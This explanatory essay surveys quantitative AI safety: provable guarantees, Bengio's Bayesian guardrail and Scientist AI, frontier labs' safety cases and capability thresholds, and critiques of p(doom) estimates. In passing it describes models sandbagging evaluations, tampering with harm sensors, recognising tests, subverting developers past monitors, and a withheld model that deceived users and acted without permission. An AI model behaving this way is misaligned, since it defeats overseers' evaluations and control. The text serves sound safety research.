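Suppose an AI controls an electric water heater, and the specification is that the water must not exceed 90°C at any time during the day. According to the world model, the water starts below 90°C, a minute of heating warms it by at most 3°C, and it never gets warmer while the heater is off. The thermometer is accurate to within 1°C unless it fails, which has a probability of at most one in a million in any minute. A simple program lets the AI turn on the heater for a minute only when the thermometer reads 86°C or less.

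While the thermometer works, a reading of 86°C means that the water is at most 87°C, so a minute of heating can take it no higher than 90°C. At higher readings, the heater stays off. The water can exceed the limit only if the thermometer fails, and a day has 1,440 minutes, so

P(water exceeds 90°C during the day, given W) ≤ 1,440 × 0.000001 = 0.00144

or about one day in 700. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI decides when to heat the water. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, and the bound would be the same. The true probability is probably lower, since many thermometer failures would do no harm. But if someone installs a more powerful heater, the world model is wrong and the proof no longer guarantees anything.

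Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades possible versions of each part of its framework by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scales run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers.

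| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 1: a learned black-box simulator; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | 2: written rules that a black-box AI interprets; 3: formal rules for a few limited properties; 6: formal rules for comprehensive safety | A complete account of what people might want in every context |
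| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The scale for world models has no model at its lowest level because nobody has written down the assumptions, and none at its highest because the guarantee needs no assumptions about the world. A proof that a program sorts any list correctly can reach the highest level, but a claim that a system won't hurt anyone can't, because it depends on what people do with the output. On the scale for verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can quantify what it has left unchecked after a finite time.

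One system can mix levels, since an engineer might have an exact model of a sensor but only a rough one of the people around it. The model can list the people's possible actions without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever action they choose. Similarly, the water heater's world model gives a maximum temperature rise without assigning probabilities to smaller rises.

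How much the world model has to contain depends on the task. To guarantee that an AI has translated a program correctly from one language to another, the model needs to describe little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. It has to describe how molecules cause disease if the guarantee is that an AI will never design a dangerous DNA sequence. If that description is wrong, the DNA guarantee could fail even though the proof is flawless.

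### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the checks into machines. Programs would carry proofs that they meet a specification, and chips would run only programs with a valid proof. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would make similar checks before acting. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design software, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to defeat the safeguards at every stage.

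They doubt that anyone can prove much about a large neural network directly, because its inner workings are too messy. They would use neural networks to discover how to do a task, then have AI convert what the networks learned into ordinary code. One way to do this is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network. AI would also write the proofs, but not the program that checks them, and humans would keep control of the specifications. People have proved properties of an entire small operating system, seL4, but only with enormous effort. The plan therefore depends on AI doing such work quickly and at scale.

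Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, partly because of an argument from logic. Under Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. From this, and the fact that even the largest computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

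This is right for a computer that the axioms describe completely, since one could in principle check every state. But the proof that a system is safe may be too long for anyone to find. The axioms may also leave out a fact that the proof needs. Without the fact that a minute of heating adds at most 3°C, nobody could prove the water heater safe, though it would be just as safe. The argument gives a good reason to want proofs against a clever attacker, but it doesn't show that every system without a known proof is unsafe.

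Some of the less ambitious proposals avoid the hardest problems of specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that provably allow logins only with the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Each would be useful even if nobody ever proved a general-purpose AI safe.

### Who has to show that a system is safe

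Russell wants developers to show that their systems are safe before release. The paper he wrote with Dalrymple and colleagues puts this burden on developers when a system exceeds some level of risk or capability, and calls for evidence that justifies high confidence in its safety. A regulator following this rule would keep a system off the market if testers found nothing wrong with it but couldn't show that it was safe.

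Tegmark and Omohundro compare their version of the rule to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new medicine. The comparison supports putting the burden on developers, but not requiring mathematical proof. Drug companies meet their burden with clinical trials, which test a sample of patients. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the evidence to be empirical, theoretical or both, as long as it yields a quantitative guarantee. So someone could accept Russell's demand and still think proofs about advanced AI are unattainable.

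Formal guarantees would have other advantages for governments. A regulator could challenge the developer's assumptions because they would be written down. Rival countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other. Costs might also fall over time, since developers could reuse specifications and verification methods, whereas they have to test each new model afresh. All of this requires methods that work on general-purpose systems.

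### A bound when nobody knows the true theory

For most of what a general-purpose AI might do, nobody can write a world model and be sure it is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for a bound that holds without that certainty. Its proposed guardrail considers many theories of the world, checks each action the AI proposes while it is running, and rejects any that might be too dangerous.

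A guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from an AI's action is like a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the others can pull the average below the true chance of harm. If it adopts the most pessimistic estimate, the true chance can't be higher. But somebody can invent a theory on which almost any action ends in disaster, so the guardrail needs a way to ignore theories that the data have made implausible.

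It ranks the theories by their posterior probabilities, meaning their probabilities after Bayesian updating on the data. It then keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let p be the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm, given the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) among the theories kept

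for every action at every time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four theories started out equally likely and now have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. Under these theories, a proposed action has a 1%, 2%, 30% and 90% chance of causing harm, respectively. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' current probabilities, is 8.6%. The bound depends on α.

| α | Theories kept | Upper limit on the chance of harm | Minimum probability that the limit holds |
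|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 30% | 68% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 90% | 84% |

A lower α makes the limit more trustworthy but less useful. At α = 0.04, the guardrail would reject this action under almost any policy, even though the theory that predicts disaster has only a 5% probability.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and chance of harm, and the true chance of harm will be no higher than that theory's estimate. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Its conditions also don't fit most agents, because their actions affect what they observe next.

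Both results assume that the list of theories is countable (the theories could be numbered) and includes the true theory, with an initial probability above zero. They also assume that somebody has defined harm or supplied data about it, and that the guardrail can calculate the posterior probabilities exactly. A long list makes the bound much weaker. If the true theory starts as one of a million equally likely ones, 95% confidence requires an α below five in 100 million, so the guardrail has to keep considering theories that the data have made extremely unlikely.

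More data won't always help. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, the theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If an AI tampers with the sensor, the data will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues propose setting α low enough to keep both theories. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt at it.

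They tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers that explodes if a payout is too high, so an AI seeking large payouts has a reason to take risks. The machine's payouts depend on a hidden pattern, with 1,024 possibilities that start out equally likely, so 90% confidence requires an α below about one in 10,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most winnings. With a moderate α, it did about as well as one that averaged the theories. With a high α, the limit held more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the limit was usually too low.

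The experiment gives little reason so far to prefer the bound to the average. It also shows how small risks add up. A 10% chance of an explosion on each turn becomes a 93% chance of at least one explosion over the game's 25 turns, and even a guardrail given the true pattern allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with a risk of up to 10%.

### Scientist AI

Bengio is developing a related proposal, Scientist AI, at the nonprofit LawZero. The system would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, without trying to change the world. LawZero launched on 3 June 2025, as Bengio described in TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. It started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos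 de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was convinced that people could build AI with no hidden goals.

Developers usually train AI to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both steps can give a system goals that nobody intended. It proposes changing the data so that most text counts only as a claim. If a doctor writes that a drug works, the system learns as a fact only that the doctor wrote it. The system treats whether the drug works as a separate hypothesis and estimates its probability from all the evidence.

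Scientist AI's training would also never reward a prediction for its effects in the world. Suppose people trusted an AI so much that its forecast of a bank's failure would start a run on the bank. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after release, it would favour an AI that caused the failures it predicted. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data instead. It could still predict that its forecast would cause a run, but separate, auditable code would decide whether to release the forecast.

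Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance and define it by symmetry. Roughly, if two futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping them should make no difference to the training process. In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the AI's predictions influence the direction. An AI that treated up and down symmetrically couldn't steer the number to 5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer it to −5 as well. But it could steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out only some hidden goals.

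Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. R is the largest fraction that is dangerous in any group of predictors that training could start from and that have about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C, so if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, it would be at most one in a million.

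LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, with the predictor judging one dangerous step after another to be safe. It also argues that C should be small because nothing in training rewards harm. It describes the resulting chance as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. But the theorem assumes a limit on C, and the case for a tiny R rests on argument rather than measurement. A single bias in the predictor, such as understating every danger, could produce many of the necessary errors at once. Whether training would favour such a bias is an empirical question.

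The theorem also defines danger by the posterior probabilities, which may not match the actual risk. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still approve a harmful action. The oracle bound guards against this by using the most pessimistic plausible theory, but it also rejects many harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious inputs, or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

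The design was still incomplete in July 2026. The paper sets requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for it. Bengio told the press at LawZero's launch that he wanted to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. TRT World quotes him as saying that a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" that it monitors. He also wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, as he told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

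## Relying on safety cases and capability thresholds

The large AI developers mostly manage risk by testing what a model can do, adding precautions once it can do something dangerous and, increasingly, writing an argument that the precautions are enough. They do this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe or proving that it stays below a limit.

The main attraction of safety cases and capability thresholds is that companies can use them now. A company can find out within days whether its model solves a set of hacking tasks. To estimate the risk, it would also need information about attackers and their targets. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that governments hold much of this information, while companies know more about the models and how people use them. Because there are few past incidents, risk estimates rest mostly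 on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues consider these estimates much less certain than capability test results.

Reviewers can also see where a written argument could fail. If the argument is that a model is safe because it can't find software flaws, they know which tests to repeat. If they were given only a 0.1% chance that the model causes a disaster, they couldn't tell what would change the figure. The advantage is smaller over a risk model that gives a probability for every step.

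### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes requiring companies to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

Suppose a company claims that its new model won't help criminals break into corporate networks. Its evidence is that the model solved only 2 of 40 hacking tasks, both of which a skilled person finishes in ten minutes. The company argues that this evidence supports the claim because real break-ins require much harder work, and the testers gave the model all the tools, attempts and extra training that a criminal could.

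A reviewer can challenge the evidence, the argument or the claim. The evidence is misleading if the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The argument fails if criminals mostly get in by deceiving employees, which the tasks didn't test. The claim may be too narrow because it leaves out attacks on private individuals.

This kind of safety case is called an inability argument. It is the simplest kind, but it no longer holds once the model gains the ability. The company then has to argue that its safeguards prevent harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

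In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a template by Goemans and colleagues to examine a fuller inability argument. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting subclaims are that the system wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

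The second subclaim is much harder to support because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. The company argues that it would need at most seven days to notice a new kind of attack and take the model offline, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch off the model.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the case. For example, new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks, and managers under pressure to keep a system running have ignored shutdown procedures. Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking such cases. Under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The company has to refute the doubt, change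 the system or the argument, or accept the remaining risk openly.

The company has to assess the risk before accepting it, which makes its reasoning circular. It chose monitoring because it couldn't foresee the attacks, but to judge how much a gap in the monitoring matters, it has to estimate the harm from those same attacks. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this problem affects many safety cases for advanced AI. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, which means arguing that the consequences of an unforeseen event would be manageable.

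### What happens when doubts add up

A decision maker who receives a safety case will still want to know how far to trust it. Suppose the case needs ten subclaims to be true, and the company is 95% confident in each. If they are independent, its confidence in all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. To be 95% confident in all ten, the company would have to be about 99.5% confident in each.

Confidence in a set of ten subclaims, each held with 95% confidence, depends on how their possible failures are related. It is 95% if all ten rely on the same test and would fail together, about 60% if they are independent, and 50% if no two can fail together. The remaining 40% or so in the independent case is the chance that at least one subclaim is false, not the probability of harm, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

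Barrett and colleagues work through the seven-day argument with illustrative numbers. Each subclaim needs good evidence and an assumption about that evidence, such as that its source is reliable.

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the assumption | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects a new attack within a day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The company revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
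| The company takes the model offline within a day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

They also assign 80% confidence to the step from these three subclaims to the seven-day limit. Multiplying this by the confidence in each subclaim gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80, or about 17%. A more cautious method adds up the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts come to 150%, so this method can't guarantee any confidence above zero.

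With either method, 95% confidence in this small part of the case would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven numbers. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and the full safety case has many more parts.

The arithmetic also gives a lower score to a company that states an assumption its competitor leaves out, even though the more thorough argument is better. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the score by hand to compensate, but these adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

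### How authors of quantified cases respond

Bloomfield and Rushby propose checking whether a safety case's argument is logically sound before calculating any probabilities. They would use the probabilities mainly for less critical systems and treat absolute figures with caution. This is sensible, but it leaves decision makers without a probability they can trust for the systems that worry them most.

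The numbers may still help a company decide which doubt to investigate first. Suppose, in the example, that refuting the doubt about slow detection would raise confidence in that piece of evidence from 60% to 85%. Confidence in the seven-day limit would then rise from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about managers would raise it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues rank doubts by combining this gain with the probability that the doubt is justified and the effort of finding out, and they would investigate slow detection first. With equal weights, however, the gain hardly affects their ranking because the other two numbers are much larger, and slow detection would come first even if the gain were left out.

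Another response is to support one claim with several arguments. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, and either would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But the arguments have to rely on different evidence. A second set of capability tests adds little to the first if the model can recognise both and underperform.

A company can also include a probability in the claim. It could claim that the chance of misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is at most 1%, rather than that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Barrett and colleagues note that a weaker claim like this may be easier to support with confidence. But supporting it requires an estimate of the probability, so risk modelling again becomes part of the safety case.

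More complicated methods, such as Bayesian networks, can represent related doubts but require more numbers. To get them, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts. They value this approach because others can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. The estimates can still be inaccurate, which is also the weakness of SaferAI's simulated experts. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method could deliver the confidence needed for catastrophic harms, but they still recommend the exercise because it improves safety cases.

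### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise between modelling risk and testing capabilities. Regulators or companies would first set risk thresholds, the highest levels of risk they would accept. For example, they might require that an AI system not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Companies would then use these limits to help choose capability thresholds, on which they would base most of their decisions.

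In an invented example, a regulator decides that a model may add at most $50 million a year to the expected damage from ransomware. A risk model estimates the added damage at $15 million for an AI that can solve medium hacking tasks, $40 million for hard tasks and $90 million for very hard tasks. An AI company therefore sets its capability threshold at very hard tasks. If a new model can solve them, the company has to add safeguards that bring the estimate below $50 million before release. Its testers only need to find out which tasks the model can solve.

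The main weakness is that the risk model may be wrong. If the true damage is twice the estimate, an AI that can solve hard tasks already adds $80 million, and the company releases it without further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform the thresholds alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having a backup for every important safeguard.

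They would also let risk estimates influence individual decisions. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to stop the release. Or it might have to run extra tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. As estimates became more reliable, companies could give them more weight.

One argument for setting the limit in advance is that it prevents a company from seeing an estimate and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. But the company can still adjust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a strict limit makes this more tempting, and that the uncertainty in risk estimates makes it easy to give a convenient answer. They suggest using outside assessors and giving each a different part of the problem. For a biological attack, one might judge how much the AI helps people obtain a pathogen and another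 how much it helps them release it, so that neither could easily manipulate the overall estimate.

Their proposal leaves companies a lot of freedom. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate suggests is too high, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. That is reasonable while estimates are poor, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company's reasons were good or just convenient. Koessler and colleagues see regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, and regulators would also have to check the estimates.

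### What the companies measure

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework built on capability thresholds. None seemed to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The companies had begun to trace how a capability might lead to harm, but they mostly asked whether large-scale harm was possible, not how likely it was. Anthropic planned to consider likelihood later. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares three such policies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

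*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines two capability thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing paths to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

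These thresholds are levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk gets a threshold only if it is measurable and meets other criteria. The 2025 framework treats sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, only as a research topic, although it could make the other measurements worthless.

A capability threshold can delay training and increase computing needs even before anyone is sure that a model has crossed it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported in August 2026 that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. After these two developments, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier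 AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they probably can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

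According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation has to cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague from outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. These rules require a search for defeaters, but everyone involved works for OpenAI.

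The guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits that would block a run. Such limits are based on behaviour in tests. Test results also led OpenAI to withhold another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor had, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the interview. OpenAI could act on these results without estimating how much harm the model would have caused.

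By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or release. OpenAI also brought in outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to test four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
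- Strong tests don't bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Safety does not require all four of these claims to hold, so it would be a mistake to multiply the confidence in each. Monitors that can detect the reasoning behind subversion might catch a model even if its training encouraged subversion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training encouraged subversion and a 20% chance that monitors would then miss it. The chance of undetected subversion from this cause is 2%. But the 20% has to apply to models whose training encouraged subversion, and it could be much higher if the same training also taught them to hide their reasoning.

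### The size of the risk

Risk modellers object that a company can follow all these procedures without stating how much risk remains. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but a reader can't tell from that phrase whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would be acceptable.

Capability thresholds may be too strict for some dangers and too lax for others. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a company ignores how likely a harm is, it may hold back a model even when other factors would prevent that harm. They add that thresholds set without risk estimates may allow much more risk from one capability than from another, so that the company misdirects its safety budget.

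Established risk management follows a different order, in which an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, then estimates the likelihood and consequences of harm, and compares that estimate with the accepted level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that safety practices for advanced AI are often inconsistent with such frameworks and may even undermine them.

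A defender of capability thresholds can reply that an unreliable estimate of the remaining risk would only look more rigorous than a threshold. This is a fair reason not to base a release decision solely on the estimate, but a weaker reason not to make one, because a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down.

The gap between measurement and harm could grow if companies agree on shared limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base these limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among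 eight equally likely options.

Perplexity is a very indirect measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare across laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one could plan and carry out a cyberattack.

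## The case against using catastrophe probabilities in policy

Developers that rely on capability thresholds seldom estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction, often called p(doom). These estimates became a public issue in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed as people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

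Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI development based on estimates of the probability of extinction, but they accept such estimates as academic research and think companies may find them useful. They would also let governments use forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or effects on jobs, because these milestones occur often enough to show who predicts them well.

### Why no method supplies the number

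Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither past frequencies, nor theory, nor personal judgement can justify a probability of extinction by AI. Using past frequencies requires a reference class of similar events, and the choice of class matters far more for AI extinction risk than for car insurance. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that even political events that seem unique belong to some reference class. No country had ever left the euro, but a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

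This objection also applies to optimists. Someone who says the risk is tiny because no technology has ever wiped out humanity has chosen a reference class too. The blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* calls such exchanges "reference class tennis" and points out that each side has to argue for its base rate.

Theory is no better a basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the human brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

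The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor say only excuses forecasters from explaining themselves. Even a forecaster with a model has to estimate the chance that the model is wrong, and can't calculate that chance from the model itself. Suppose a model puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. If the forecaster guesses that there is a 1% chance the model is worthless, and a 10% risk of extinction in that case, the total risk is about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that total comes from the two guesses. The same is true in principle of a nuclear reactor model, but engineers can check parts of that model against decades of operation.

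### What a government owes the people it restricts

Governments often have to act on poor evidence, so unreliability alone doesn't rule these numbers out. But there is also a political objection. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download owes an explanation to the companies and users it burdens. It can offer them only intuition if that is all the forecaster has.

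The estimated probability matters because the possible loss is so large. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could justify stopping AI development, while a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. The comparison is fair when someone would halt AI development over a one-in-a-billion risk, but less so when they believe the risk is 1%, since people take precautions against risks much smaller than that.

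Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times smaller.

### Can a track record expose exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that past success in one subject justifies trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimates in another. If someone who had correctly predicted many elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

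Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no one can tell from a forecaster's scores whether the forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F reports the true probability, while forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened), and about a trillion on the Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome). They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

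Their footnote gives only orders of magnitude. If G's floor is ε, the two differ on a fraction ε of events, and F's average advantage on the logarithmic score is proportional to ε². The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of that advantage, so it is about 1/ε⁴, or 100 million when ε is 0.01. Working it out in full gives an advantage of ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. The variance of a single score is 0.25, so

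N ≈ 1.645² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%. On their own assumptions, the problem is worse than they say.

But they also assume that F and G forecast different events. Most of the difference between their scores is then luck, because one of them may have had more predictable events. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, and that luck cancels out.

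| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same for both | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Same for both, with every true probability below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

In the last row, about 7 of the 1,400 events happen. On the logarithmic score, F gains about 7 points on G from the events that don't happen and loses about 3.5 on those that do, so F is ahead on average. G still scores higher by chance about one time in twenty.

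Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If a forecaster assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because a true rate of 1% would produce no events only about 5% of the time. This test can detect exaggerated forecasts at least down to about 1%, but ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events.

After the recalculation, what matters in the argument is whether forecasting skill carries over from one kind of event to another, a doubt that never depended on the thought experiment. A forecasting site could collect a thousand questions about rare events, such as coups or bank failures, but it couldn't show that someone who is accurate about coups is also accurate about extinction.

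Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to estimate high. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, one in 10,000 or one in a million can expect the best score by reporting the average, 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. But the average is also the right probability for a decision, because it is how often the event would happen over many such cases. The average depends almost entirely on the highest figure the forecaster takes seriously, and this is its real weakness.

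The objection about selection bias is harder to answer. People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, and perhaps to take up forecasting. If they share a bias about extinction, there is no series of outcomes that would correct it, as a few votes would correct a shared bias about elections.

### How estimates come to differ so widely

The blogger titotal also thinks the numbers confuse more than they inform, as *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* explains. One of the reasons is that answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in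 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Experts may also be harder to sway than the public.

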